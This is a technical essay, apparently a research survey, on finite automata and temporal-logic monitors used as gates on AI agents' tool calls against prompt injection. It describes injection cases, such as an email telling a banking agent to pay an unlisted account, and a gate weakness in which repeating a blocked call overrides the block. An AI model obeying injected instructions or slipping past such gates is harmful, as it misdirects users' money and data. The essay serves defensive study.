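# The limits of finite automata as guardrails for AI agents

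## Finite automata as guards on an agent's tool calls

An AI agent, in current usage, is a large language model connected to tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as an inbox or a bank account. The model acts by writing a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with arguments, such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result as text, which becomes part of the model's input when it writes its next call. A trace is the sequence of calls and results in one run of the agent.

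Tool results therefore reach the model in the same form as instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) notes that a language model works directly on text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data, so anyone who can place text where the agent will read it can place instructions there. This attack is called prompt injection. For example, an invoice may contain a sentence telling the agent to send the payment to a different account, and the agent will sometimes do so.

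Prompt injection still succeeds in a small fraction of attempts. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are models from 2025, and later ones may do better, but the rates are per attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, built without a language model, that limit what the system can do.

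A gate is a safeguard of this kind. It sits between the model and the tools and allows or blocks each call before it runs. It does this according to a policy, a rule that defines which traces are allowed. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the language model proposes an action and a separate program decides whether to allow it. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) is a single function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and a store of facts, and returns either "allow" or "block" with a reason. Most work on gates for agents is this recent, and much of it exists only as preprints.

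Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. Its first version has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking) and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal planted in data the agent will read. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings. After each run, fixed functions check the environment's state to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met.

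### From automaton to gate

A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a finite alphabet, the set of symbols it can read. One state is the start state, and some are accepting states. A transition table gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. The automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, with its current state as its only memory, and accepts the sequence if it ends in an accepting state.

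To use a finite automaton as a gate, a designer assigns a symbol to each kind of tool call that the gate can tell apart. When the model proposes a call, the gate checks the automaton's transition table for the next state. If the table gives an accepting state, the call runs and the automaton moves to that state. Otherwise, the gate blocks the call.

Guards of this sort are much older than AI agents. Schneider introduced the security automaton in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) to describe what operating systems, firewalls and similar monitors can enforce by watching a program's steps. His smallest example has two states and prohibits a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The start state permits every step. A file read moves the automaton to the second state, which has no transition for a send. The monitor terminates any program that attempts a step for which the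 current state has no transition.

Schneider's definition of a security automaton allows countably infinite sets of states and symbols, and lets a transition apply any computable yes/no test to the symbol. A finite automaton is the special case in which both sets are finite, which is a much more severe restriction than it looks.

Agent gates also respond to violations differently from Schneider's monitor, which halts the run. Halting is seldom useful when the model could try something else, so a gate can refuse the one call and let the run continue. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses the established terms "truncation automaton" for a monitor that halts the run and "suppression automaton" for one that drops the offending action and continues. *NOMOS* returns an error that identifies the rule and the sentence of the written policy behind it, so that the model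 can plan again. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) had already provided the theory for this approach. It took a logic expressive enough to contain the usual temporal logics, identified a fragment of it for "nothing bad happens" properties, and gave a procedure for turning formulas in that fragment into monitors that enforce them only by dropping actions.

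### Two rules in one table

An assistant that can read a customer's records and send messages might have to follow two rules. It must authenticate before access, and it must send nothing after the user has revoked access. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a preprint on the theory of agent gates, treats both as standard policies.

The gate needs only four symbols. It can block `access`, a call that reads a record, and `send`, a call that sends a message. It can only observe `auth`, a successful authentication, and `revoke`, the user's withdrawal of permission, so the columns for those two contain no blocked entries. The gate tracks whether the user has authenticated and whether the user has revoked permission, which gives four states.

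| State | `auth` | `access` | `send` | `revoke` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New (start) | Verified | blocked | New | Revoked |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified and revoked |
| Revoked | Verified and revoked | blocked | blocked | Revoked |
| Verified and revoked | Verified and revoked | Verified and revoked | blocked | Verified and revoked |

All four states are accepting. A "blocked" entry stands for a transition into a fifth, rejecting state. The gate never enters that state because it blocks the call and stays in its current state.

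In the trace `access`, `auth`, `access`, `send`, `revoke`, `send`, the machine starts in New, where `access` is blocked. The model receives an error and authenticates the user, which moves the machine to Verified. The second `access` and the first `send` both run. The user then revokes access, which moves the machine to the state "Verified and revoked". Suppose the record contained an injected line asking for a copy of the file to be sent to an outside address, and the model now proposes that message. The table blocks `send` in this state, so the message doesn't go out. The wording of the injection can't change this because the text isn't an input to the table.

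The table is the product of two smaller automata, one for authentication and one for revocation, so each of its states pairs a state from one with a state from the other. Schneider pointed out that running several security automata over the same steps, and rejecting whenever any of them rejects, enforces all their policies at once.

The bottom row still allows `access` after revocation because the rule as written covers only sending. An author who wanted revocation to end access too would change that entry to "blocked". The two revoked states would then treat every later sequence of calls the same way, so a single state could replace them.

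### What a gate can enforce at all

Both rules in the example are safety properties, which means that every violation occurs at some finite point and nothing afterward can repair it. Formally, let P be the set of infinite traces that the policy allows. P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P has a finite prefix u such that no infinite continuation of u is in P. We call such a u a bad prefix. For example, if `access` comes before `auth`, the trace up to and including that `access` is a bad prefix.

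Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor can observe only the steps taken so far, and the program may stop at any moment, so the monitor must forbid a partial run that violates the policy even if later steps would have corrected the violation. If it rejects a run, it must also do so after finitely many steps. These two requirements rule out everything except safety properties, but they don't make every safety property enforceable. For example, "nobody waits longer than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property that a monitor can't enforce, because it can't stop time from passing.

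"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because no finite trace can show that it has failed. The confirmation may still come. Ray points out that a gate that does not interfere with compliant runs must therefore allow the payment, since the next call may be the confirmation, and that the gate cannot recover the money afterwards.

Yet a finite automaton can check this policy on finished traces with just two states, "nothing outstanding" and "confirmation owed". Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity*, a preprint about attacks on web servers, use the same pattern to distinguish recognising a policy from enforcing it. They prove that, among the policies a finite automaton can recognise, a gate that leaves every compliant trace untouched can enforce exactly the prefix-closed ones, in which every beginning of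 an allowed trace is also allowed. This policy allows `pay`, `confirm` but not `pay` alone, so such a gate can't enforce it, even with more states or memory.

A designer can instead enforce a stricter rule, for instance that after a payment the gate refuses every call except the confirmation. The agent may still stop without confirming. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* makes the same point about suppression gates in general, that they can prevent a wrong action but cannot force a right one, and that the remaining failures are omissions.

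Enforcement theory has two terms that help describe the drawback of stricter policies. An enforcer is sound if it always upholds the policy and transparent if it steps in only when necessary, as Cassar explained in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018). A gate that blocks every call to every tool is sound for both rules in the table but useless, so soundness alone is little reason to use a gate.

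### What finiteness buys

The example gate stores one of four states, which takes two bits no matter how many calls the agent has made. Each check is a single table lookup, and the time it takes does not grow with the length of the run. By contrast, Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), keeps a list of the inputs and outputs of every call so far, along with information about the state of the tools, and checks each proposed call against that list.

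The other advantage of finite automata is that a program can check a policy for mistakes before the gate runs. For example, it can check whether a rule can ever fire. If a rule can never fire, someone has probably misspelled a tool's name, or another rule already blocks every trace that would lead there. The program searches for a path through the table from the start state to the entry where the rule blocks. This search always ends with an answer because there are only finitely many states to visit. A program can also decide whether two versions of a policy allow the same traces. Stronger machines don't guarantee that such checks are possible. Ray adapts a classical result to show that once a policy language has two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero, no program can decide for every policy whether a given rule can ever fire.

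There is also some evidence that agents behave simply enough for small transition tables. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reconstructs finite automata from recorded runs using alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols, although the runs last tens to hundreds of steps. However, the symbols name activities, and the automata describe what agents tend to do. A policy can depend on details that these symbols omit.

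### Arguments lost in the alphabet

In Ray's formal model, a call consists of an action type from a finite list and the data that go with it. The data can take infinitely many values, so there are infinitely many possible calls. A finite automaton can read only finitely many distinct symbols, so someone has to write a mapping from calls to symbols. The automaton can't check anything the mapping discards, no matter how many states it has.

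In AgentDojo's banking environment, one user task asks the agent to pay the bill in a file named `bill-december-2023.txt`, and one of the attacker's goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Both involve a transfer. If the alphabet has only one symbol for transfers, the gate can't distinguish an honest payment from a theft, so in any given state it must allow both or block both. The worked example has the same problem, because the `send` that it allowed in the Verified state could have been a reply to the customer or the customer's whole file being sent to a stranger.

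A finer alphabet partly solves this problem. A test such as "amount at most 500" splits the transfer symbol in two, and the alphabet stays finite as long as the list of tests is fixed. But a fixed list of tests cannot compare a new value with an arbitrary one from earlier in the run. To do that, the machine must store the earlier value, using something such as a register or a separate small state for each value.

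The mapping can also be wrong because it misses some actions. Schneider's two-state automaton is meant to stop messages from being sent after a file is read. He warned that it works only if the predicate for "send" covers every way of sending, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For an office agent, a calendar invitation with text in its description may well count as a message.

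The automaton's input symbols must also come from a trustworthy source. *NOMOS* takes facts only from tool results and the user's turns, so a model manipulated into stating "the user approved this" does not change what the gate allows. Sometimes the traces lack the necessary information. Kekatos (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed existing collections of agent traces, including AgentDojo's, through a formal monitor and found that they rarely record approvals and never record timestamps, so an automaton cannot enforce deadlines on them.

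### Histories that a fixed set of states cannot separate

The other source of failure arises even when calls take no arguments. Suppose an agent books theatre seats through two such calls, `reserve` and `release`, and the policy is that releases may never outnumber reservations at any point in the trace. This is a safety property, because nothing later in the trace can undo the first excess release. No finite automaton recognises this policy, even though the alphabet has only two symbols.

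The reason is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Two histories are equivalent under a policy if each possible continuation is either allowed after both or forbidden after both. (The two revoked states became interchangeable in this way after the change to the bottom row.) The theorem states that a finite automaton can recognise the policy if and only if the possible histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest such automaton.

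In the theatre example, five releases in a row are allowed after five reservations, but after three reservations the fourth release breaks the rule. A history of three reservations is therefore not equivalent to a history of five, and the same argument works for any two different numbers. Each number of reservations needs its own class, so there are infinitely many classes.

No automaton with 100 states can enforce the rule that an agent never makes more releases than reservations. Suppose the automaton is run from its start state on 0 reservations, then on 1, 2 and so on up to 100. Because it has only 100 states, two of these 101 sequences, with i and j reservations and i smaller than j, must end in the same state. If j releases follow, the automaton gives the same verdicts in both cases. But all j releases are permitted after j reservations, while release number i + 1 is a violation after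 i reservations, so the automaton either blocks a permitted release or allows a forbidden one. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer sequences, but adding a single counter solves the problem.

A designer who wants to use a finite automaton can still build a sound gate by making the policy stricter, for example by also forbidding more than 100 outstanding reservations. The stricter policy needs one state for each count from 0 to 100, and any gate that enforces it also enforces the original. But the gate is no longer transparent, because it refuses a 101st outstanding reservation, which the original policy allows. Whether that matters depends on how often legitimate runs need more than 100 outstanding reservations.

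### Impossible, or only far too large

If the theatre really has 100 seats, the cap is part of the policy, and the automaton with 101 states enforces it exactly. If the agent handles ten such theatres, each with its own pair of calls, a finite automaton is still possible in principle. But it needs a state for every combination of the ten counts, which is 101 to the tenth power, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰, too many to write out in a table. People easily confuse this problem, called state explosion, with the impossibility that the Myhill–Nerode theorem establishes, because in both cases a finite automaton won't work in practice.

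The remedies differ, though. The ten theatres need little memory, since ten counts of seven bits each come to 70 bits. A single automaton for all ten is large only because it lists every combination of counts as a separate state. Since the theatres do not interact, ten automata of 101 states each can do the same work side by side, with 1,010 states in total. The state counts multiply again when rules interact and someone wants to analyse them together. Each independent yes/no fact also doubles the number of states. Two facts gave four states in the worked example; twenty would give about a million, and forty about a trillion.

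Schneider acknowledged in 2000 that some safety properties need unbounded storage, such as the requirement that a variable always equal the sum of its own past values. But the policies that real systems enforce seemed to him to need only modest storage, and he saw no reason for specialised ones to be different. That still looks right when storage is measured in bits, because no agent would run long enough to overflow a 64-bit counter. However, an automaton with one named state per situation would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states to represent the same counter. Schneider's conclusion therefore applies only to automata that keep their state in variables, as his own larger examples do.

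The impossibility result may also have little practical force on short runs for rules that only count calls. The longest user tasks in AgentDojo's first version chain up to 18 calls. If a trace can contain no more than 18 calls, the seat count stays between 0 and 18, and an automaton with 19 states can enforce the original theatre policy exactly.

A policy that compares data values can require a very large automaton even when the trace is short. Suppose that one call returns a six-digit code and the next call must carry the same code. The trace is only two calls long, but the automaton needs at least a million states, one for each code it might have to match, whereas a single register could store the code. If the value is text of unlimited length, no finite number of states is enough.

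## Rules about the order of calls, written in temporal logic

A transition table for two rules fits on a page, but one for twenty would be tedious to write by hand. A designer can instead write each rule as a formula in a temporal logic and have a program generate the table. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about programs that run indefinitely. Agent runs end, so they are better suited to LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi described in 2013.

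An LTLf formula starts from a finite list of atomic propositions, each of which is true or false at every call in the trace. For example, `read` is true at a call to `read_inbox`, and `send` is true at a call to `send_email`. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next") holds if there is a next call and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at this call or a later one.
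- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds at this call and at every later one.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at this call or a later one, and φ holds at every call before that.

At the last call of a trace, X φ is false whatever φ is. A weak version, N φ, is often useful: it is true at the last call and otherwise means the same as X φ.

### From a formula to three states

The rule "read the inbox before sending mail" becomes

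(¬send U read) ∨ G ¬send

The left half requires the agent to send no mail until it reads the inbox. It also requires the agent to read the inbox at some point, which the rule does not require, so the right half allows runs in which the agent never sends mail. φ denotes the whole formula.

To translate φ, a program works out what each possible call leaves for the rest of the trace to satisfy. It uses two identities, which split a formula into a condition on the current call and a condition on the remainder:

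a U b = b ∨ (a ∧ X(a U b))

G a = a ∧ N(G a)

If the current call is `read_inbox`, then `read` is true and the left half holds, so any continuation of the trace is allowed and the remaining formula is "true". If the current call is `send_email`, then `read` and ¬send are both false, so both halves fail and the remaining formula is "false". Any other call leaves ¬send U read in the left half and G ¬send in the right half, so the remaining formula is φ again.

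Only three formulas can therefore remain, and they become the states of the automaton.

| What remains | `read_inbox` | `send_email` | any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ (start) | true | false | φ |
| true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false |

A state is accepting if the trace may stop there. The states "true" and φ are both accepting. φ is accepting because a run that ends without any mail satisfies G ¬send. A gate blocks `send_email` in the start state, the only call that leads from an accepting state to "false".

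The same procedure works for every LTLf formula. Each remaining formula combines parts of the original using "and" and "or", and n parts have at most 2^(2^n) combinations that differ in meaning. The procedure therefore always ends with a finite automaton. The number of states is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and some formulas do produce automata that large.

Ordering rules like the one above need only tiny automata, but rules about exact distances between calls need much larger ones. Suppose the agent may send mail only if it read the inbox exactly 20 calls earlier. The formula needs about 20 nested "next" operators, but the automaton must record which of the last 20 calls were reads, because each of them may matter later. That takes 2^20 states, about a million.

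### A rule that two states can enforce and LTLf cannot express

Finite automata can express every rule that LTLf formulas can, and some that they can't. For example, suppose a call named `toggle_mute` switches a customer's notifications off if they are on, and on if they are off. The policy forbids `send` while notifications are off. An automaton can enforce this with two live states, "on" and "off", by switching between them at each toggle.

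The automaton tracks whether the number of toggles so far is odd or even, which LTLf can't express. For every LTLf formula, there is a length beyond which adding one more toggle to a run of toggles doesn't change whether the formula is true. LTLf is exactly as expressive as first-order logic on finite sequences, and finite automata are more expressive than that. In the same paper, De Giacomo and Vardi proposed a second logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which adds regular expressions and is as expressive as finite automata.

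The practical loss is small. A designer could have the toggle tool return the new setting and write the rule about that result. Most rules about order depend only on whether something has happened yet, and LTLf can express those.

### Predicates on arguments

The propositions so far tested only which tool the agent called, but they can also test the call's arguments. A symbolic automaton is a finite automaton whose transitions are labeled with predicates on the current call, such as "amount above 500", instead of individual symbols, so the set of possible calls can be infinite.

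Consider the rule that a transfer above 500 needs an earlier approval. It uses three predicates: the call is `approve`, the call is `transfer`, and the amount is above 500. With `large` for a call that satisfies both of the last two, the rule is

(¬large U approve) ∨ G ¬large

This has the same shape as the inbox rule, and the translation gives the same three states with different labels on the transitions.

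The predicates don make the policy harder for a finite automaton to check. Each of the k predicates is true or false of a given call, so every call produces one of at most 2^k patterns of truth values. Two calls with the same pattern enable the same transitions in every state. A designer can therefore treat each pattern as one symbol and use an ordinary automaton with at most 2^k symbols. Three predicates give at most eight patterns, and here only four can occur: an approval, a large transfer, a small transfer, and anything else. When predicates involve arithmetic, a constraint solver can rule out impossible patterns, such as an amount that is both at most 500 and above 1,000.

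### Why no list of predicates can compare two calls

Suppose the agent may reply only to the sender of the message it has just opened. After `open(x)`, the call `reply(y)` is allowed only if x and y are the same address. Each predicate of a symbolic automaton tests a single call, but this rule compares the addresses in two calls.

Suppose a designer tries to enforce the rule with k predicates. These can produce at most 2^k patterns, so among any 2^k + 1 addresses there are at least two, a and b, for which `reply(a)` and `reply(b)` produce the same pattern. After `open(a)`, the automaton cannot distinguish the permitted `reply(a)` from the forbidden `reply(b)`. Adding states doesn't help, because the automaton receives the same sequence of patterns in both cases. Adding predicates only raises the number of addresses needed to guarantee such a pair, and with ten predicates 1,025 addresses are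 enough. To enforce the rule, the gate therefore has to store the address from the `open` call.

### Where three agent gates keep their memory

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) keeps the automaton finite and puts the extra memory outside it. In its system, ContrAgent, each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent, both written as LTLf formulas. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the service fails, the monitor can attribute the failure to the environment.

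Before each call, ContrAgent evaluates all its predicates and passes only the true/false results to the automaton. For the rule "at most two transfers", ordinary code counts the transfers, and the automaton receives only whether the count is still at most two. Context keys are named slots that hold values such as the caller's identity, and a predicate can test whether an argument equals the stored value. If the framework stored the sender of the opened message in such a slot, the reply rule would become a single proposition. The automaton is therefore finite, but the gate as a whole is not, since its counters have no upper limit and its slots can hold any value. A numeric predicate compares one quantity with a constant, so the theatre rule that releases may never outnumber reservations would need a new counter for the difference between the two.

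*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a language of the same name that has the LTLf operators and adds "for every" and "there exists" over values found in the trace. Rule writers can therefore require that every file the agent reads is eventually written back. They can also supply their own yes/no functions of the whole trace. The checker keeps the recorded calls and evaluates the formulas recursively on the trace up to and including the proposed call, without an automaton or a solver.

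The full language is not finite-state, but a finite automaton is enough for its many rules with fixed tool names, arguments and counts. Rules are easy to mistranslate into the language. For example, the built-in predicate `Before(read_inbox, send_email)` compares the first occurrence of each call and is false if either is missing, so a run that reads the inbox and sends nothing fails it. A rule that the agent must read the inbox before sending any email therefore also needs the clause "or `send_email` never occurs".

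Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, also keeps the whole trace. Its language has five main predicates: `Before`, `After`, `Seq`, `Forall` and `Exists`. Each can place conditions on arguments, and the ones that relate two calls can compare values between them. The rule that the agent must open a file before reading it is

`Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)`

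The second argument, `True`, makes the rule apply to every read. The last argument requires the two file names to match. A finite automaton can't check this when names are unlimited, as the argument about addresses showed, so Agent-C is not finite-state. Its conditions can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to records held by the tools. Agent-C translates its rules into first-order logic, with variables that range over positions in the trace.

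### Asking whether a compliant continuation exists

Agent-C checks every proposed call with Z3, an SMT solver. An SMT solver takes a logical formula about numbers, strings and other data, and searches for values that make it true. Agent-C appends the proposed call to the trace and uses the solver to check whether any continuation satisfies the entire specification. If the solver finds one, the call can run. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

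Agent-C's test catches dead ends that a rule-by-rule check misses. Suppose one rule requires a notice to the customer after every refund, and another forbids notices once the agent has closed the account. The agent makes a refund and then proposes to close the account before sending the notice. Neither rule alone forbids closing the account, but Agent-C's test rejects the call because no continuation after it can satisfy both rules.

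ContrAgent evaluates each contract separately, so if these rules were in two contracts, it would let the call through and find the missing notice only at the end of the session. Putting both rules in one contract might not prevent this. To avoid building large automata, ContrAgent stores only the remaining formula and rewrites it after each call, so the computation per call doesn't depend on the length of the run. It reports a violation when that formula simplifies to "false". A formula such as "a notice eventually, and never a notice" is impossible to satisfy but may not simplify to "false", and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ContrAgent can report a violation later than the point at which it becomes certain.

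A full automaton for both rules would handle this without a solver. After the account closes, the automaton would be in a state that cannot reach an accepting state, and a program can find such states in advance. However, the rules must share one table, so their state counts multiply.

Agent-C's formulas can quantify over positions in the trace and include multiplication and string operations, and no solver can decide every formula of this kind. Agent-C limits each query to two minutes. Since it requires a positive answer before it accepts a call, an unanswered query can block a permitted call but can't let a violation through. ContrAgent uses Z3 only while preparing its library of contracts, to check that numeric conditions are consistent. Its tests for conflicts between contracts also use arithmetic facts, such as that "at most 5 calls" excludes "more than 7 calls".

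### How the gates performed

Models often break ordering rules, even when they get the right answer. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve procedures at five levels of difficulty, with correct runs of 2 to 50 calls. The tools did integer arithmetic and had uninformative names such as `tool_a`, so the models had to follow the instructions. Without a gate, every model did worst on the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order.

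They then ran the same procedures with two kinds of gate, using 360 runs per model in each setting. The score was the weighted share of constraints that a run satisfied. The first gate blocked a violating call and returned a warning. It raised the score for five of the seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went from 0.60 to 0.87. It lowered the score for the other two, including Qwen3-Next-80B, which went from 0.87 to 0.83. The second, stricter gate ended the run after repeated violations. It left three models below their ungated scores because their runs ended before they could recover.

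The more successful gate isn't a suitable defence against prompt injection, because if the model immediately repeats a blocked call with the same arguments, the gate treats the repeat as a deliberate override and runs the call. Such repeats were rare in the experiment, but no attacker was trying to cause them. The benchmark also didn't use the language's ability to compare values. Elkoussy and Perez generated each constraint from a correct run, so even arguments that the model had to compute appeared in the constraints as constants. Finite automata could therefore have checked every constraint.

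*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports tests on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The researchers used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 adversarial tasks in each setting, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They wrote the policies in Agent-C's language and in that of AgentSpec, a system of trigger-and-action rules. They also tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against a policy in English. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary retail tasks. Utility is the share of runs that completed the task and followed the policy.

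| Guard | Followed the policy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Agent-C's method guarantees the 100% for any run that ends normally if the formal policy is right, so that figure is less informative than it looks. The utility figures are better evidence, because a gate could also have reached 100% by refusing everything. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C with the same model, 38.7% against 35.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less because it started higher, rising from 76.5% to 80.5% on the retail tasks. In the adversarial retail tasks, it completed the forbidden goal in 29% of runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C. Across the ordinary retail and airline tasks, Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 without a guard.

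ContrAgent's checks are much faster, adding a median of 0.135 seconds per task. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit operating procedures, using 40 tasks in each of seven domains. Two of the researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software the team built on. The gate raised the share of forbidden tasks that ended correctly from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks went from 91% to 90%. Putting the procedure in the prompt reached 94% on forbidden tasks but cut success on permitted ones to 64%.

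The contracts did less well on recorded runs, detecting only 75% of the 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs from 23 models that Xiao and colleagues replayed. Correcting the most influential predicate raised the detection rate by just 0.3 percentage points, and the researchers attribute the remaining gap to rules that the library lacks.

In replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models, the gate reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. This result depended on comparing values across calls, which code outside the automaton did. The gate blocked a call with side effects if the call's target had appeared in a tool's output, had not been mentioned by the user, and was not among the task's legitimate targets. The legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a deployed gate would not have, so a deployed gate would probably do worse. Of the attacks that got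 past the gate, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted a misleading reply.

Two further tests used the contracts to grade finished runs. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records with safety labels, ContrAgent reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 91.8%, and the cases it missed depended on the meaning of the text. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn in 97–99% of the runs that ended with the correct database state.

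### Every payment is eventually confirmed

All three languages can state that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. In LTLf the rule is G(pay → F confirm), where the arrow means "if … then". A two-state automaton can check the rule on a finished trace, but a gate that doesn't interfere with compliant runs can't enforce it, because it must let the payment run before any confirmation.

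A solver doesn't help, because a compliant continuation exists when the agent proposes the payment. The gate would need to predict whether the agent will carry out that continuation.

The three systems therefore check such obligations at the end, after the money has gone. ContrAgent lists the outstanding ones when the session ends, asks the agent to fulfil them, and records a failure if it doesn't. When the model stops calling tools, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the trace may end there, and ends the run with an error status unless the answer is yes. AgentLTL checks the obligations afterwards, when it computes its score.

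Edit automata can enforce more because they can hold an action back. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker introduced them as an extension of Schneider's monitors. For each action it reads, an edit automaton moves to a new state and emits a finite, possibly empty, sequence of actions, so it can suppress an action, insert others, or release one it suppressed earlier. Aceto and colleagues note that edit automata can enforce some properties beyond safety, including infinite renewal properties, in which an infinite trace is allowed exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are allowed. Ray uses the payment rule to distinguish edit automata from gates. An edit automaton emits nothing when it reads `pay`, then emits `pay`, `confirm` when it reads `confirm`, so the payment is never sent if the confirmation doesn't come.

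Holding payments back until a confirmation arrives may need unlimited memory, because an agent might propose any number of payments before the confirmation, and the automaton must then release exactly that number. In a construction from *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), each state pairs everything emitted so far with everything currently held back, so there are infinitely many states.

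*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) cites a result by Beauquier and colleagues on which policies a finite-state edit automaton can enforce. Among the policies that finite automata can recognise, it can enforce those recognised by a finite automaton in which every cycle passes through an accepting state, once dead states (those that cannot reach an accepting state) are removed. This is because an edit automaton may have to hold back every action between one accepting state and the next. If every cycle contains an accepting state, an automaton with n states can take at most n − 1 steps without reaching one, so the edit automaton has only finitely many sequences to store. A cycle without an accepting state can repeat any number of times, so the held sequence can outgrow any finite memory.

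The payment rule fails this test because its "confirmation owed" state is not accepting, and another `pay` leaves the automaton in that state. The stricter rule, which requires a confirmation immediately after each payment, passes because the automaton never has to hold more than one payment. An ordinary gate still can't enforce it, since `pay` alone violates the rule. The condition suits the industrial controllers that Lanotte and colleagues study, which repeat short cycles of reading sensors, communicating and sending commands, each with a definite end.

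Holding calls back is awkward for an AI agent even when the memory is finite. The model may need the transaction number from `pay` to write the confirmation, but a held payment has no transaction number. If the gate waits for the confirmation while the model waits for the transaction number, neither can proceed. The gate could return a message that the payment is queued, but the agent would then need instructions for handling queued payments. Ligatti and Reddy's mandatory results automata (2010) address part of this problem by modelling the results a monitor returns as well as the actions it receives.

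Inserting actions avoids the wait. In an example from *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017), an Android app must release the media player before it stops. The edit automaton lets the app run normally, intercepts the call that stops it, and emits the release first. Similarly, a payment gate could send a standard confirmation as soon as the payment succeeds, using the payment's data. The confirmation might then arrive earlier than the agent would have sent it, so the gate would not be transparent in the strict sense. The payment would also remain unconfirmed if the confirmation service failed.

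## Paying only a payee the agent has looked up

The reply rule needs to store only one address, because only the message the agent has just opened matters. A rule about payments may depend on every account the agent has seen. Kekatos compares two runs in AgentDojo's banking environment that make the same three calls: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the transaction history lists the supplier's account as a past counterparty, and the agent sends the money to that account. In the attacked run, the inbox holds an injected instruction to "pay the March difference". The agent retrieves the same history, then sends the money to an account number that appears only in the text of the email.

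Rules about the order of calls can't separate these runs, because the order is the same. A predicate on the final call can't either, unless someone has listed the acceptable accounts in advance. The runs differ in the provenance of the account number, the record of where it came from. A policy can capture this difference by allowing the agent to pay an account only if an earlier lookup in the same run returned it.

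This policy needs only two kinds of event. The gate reads `found(p)` when a lookup returns account p, and `pay(p)` when the agent proposes a transfer to p. One call to `get_transactions` may produce dozens of `found` events. The policy requires a `found(p)` somewhere before each `pay(p)`. It is a safety property, because if a `pay(p)` comes before any `found(p)`, no later lookup can undo the violation.

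### One state for every set of payees

An ordinary finite automaton can enforce the policy when there are two possible payees, A and B. Its alphabet has a separate symbol for each event, such as `found(A)`, and it needs four live states: the agent has found neither payee, only A, only B, or both.

With n possible payees, an automaton that enforces this policy needs at least 2^n states, one for each set of accounts the agent may have found so far. For 20 payees, that is 1,048,576 states. Take any two different sets and an account p that belongs to only one of them. The policy allows `pay(p)` if the agent has found the set that contains p and forbids it if the agent has found the other set. An automaton that was in the same state after both histories would either allow or forbid `pay(p)` in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

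An automaton with a million states already fails at 20 payees, and any larger automaton fails at some larger number. If the agent may deal with accounts that nobody listed in advance, no finite automaton can enforce the policy. (In the terms of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, each set of found accounts is an equivalence class of its own.)

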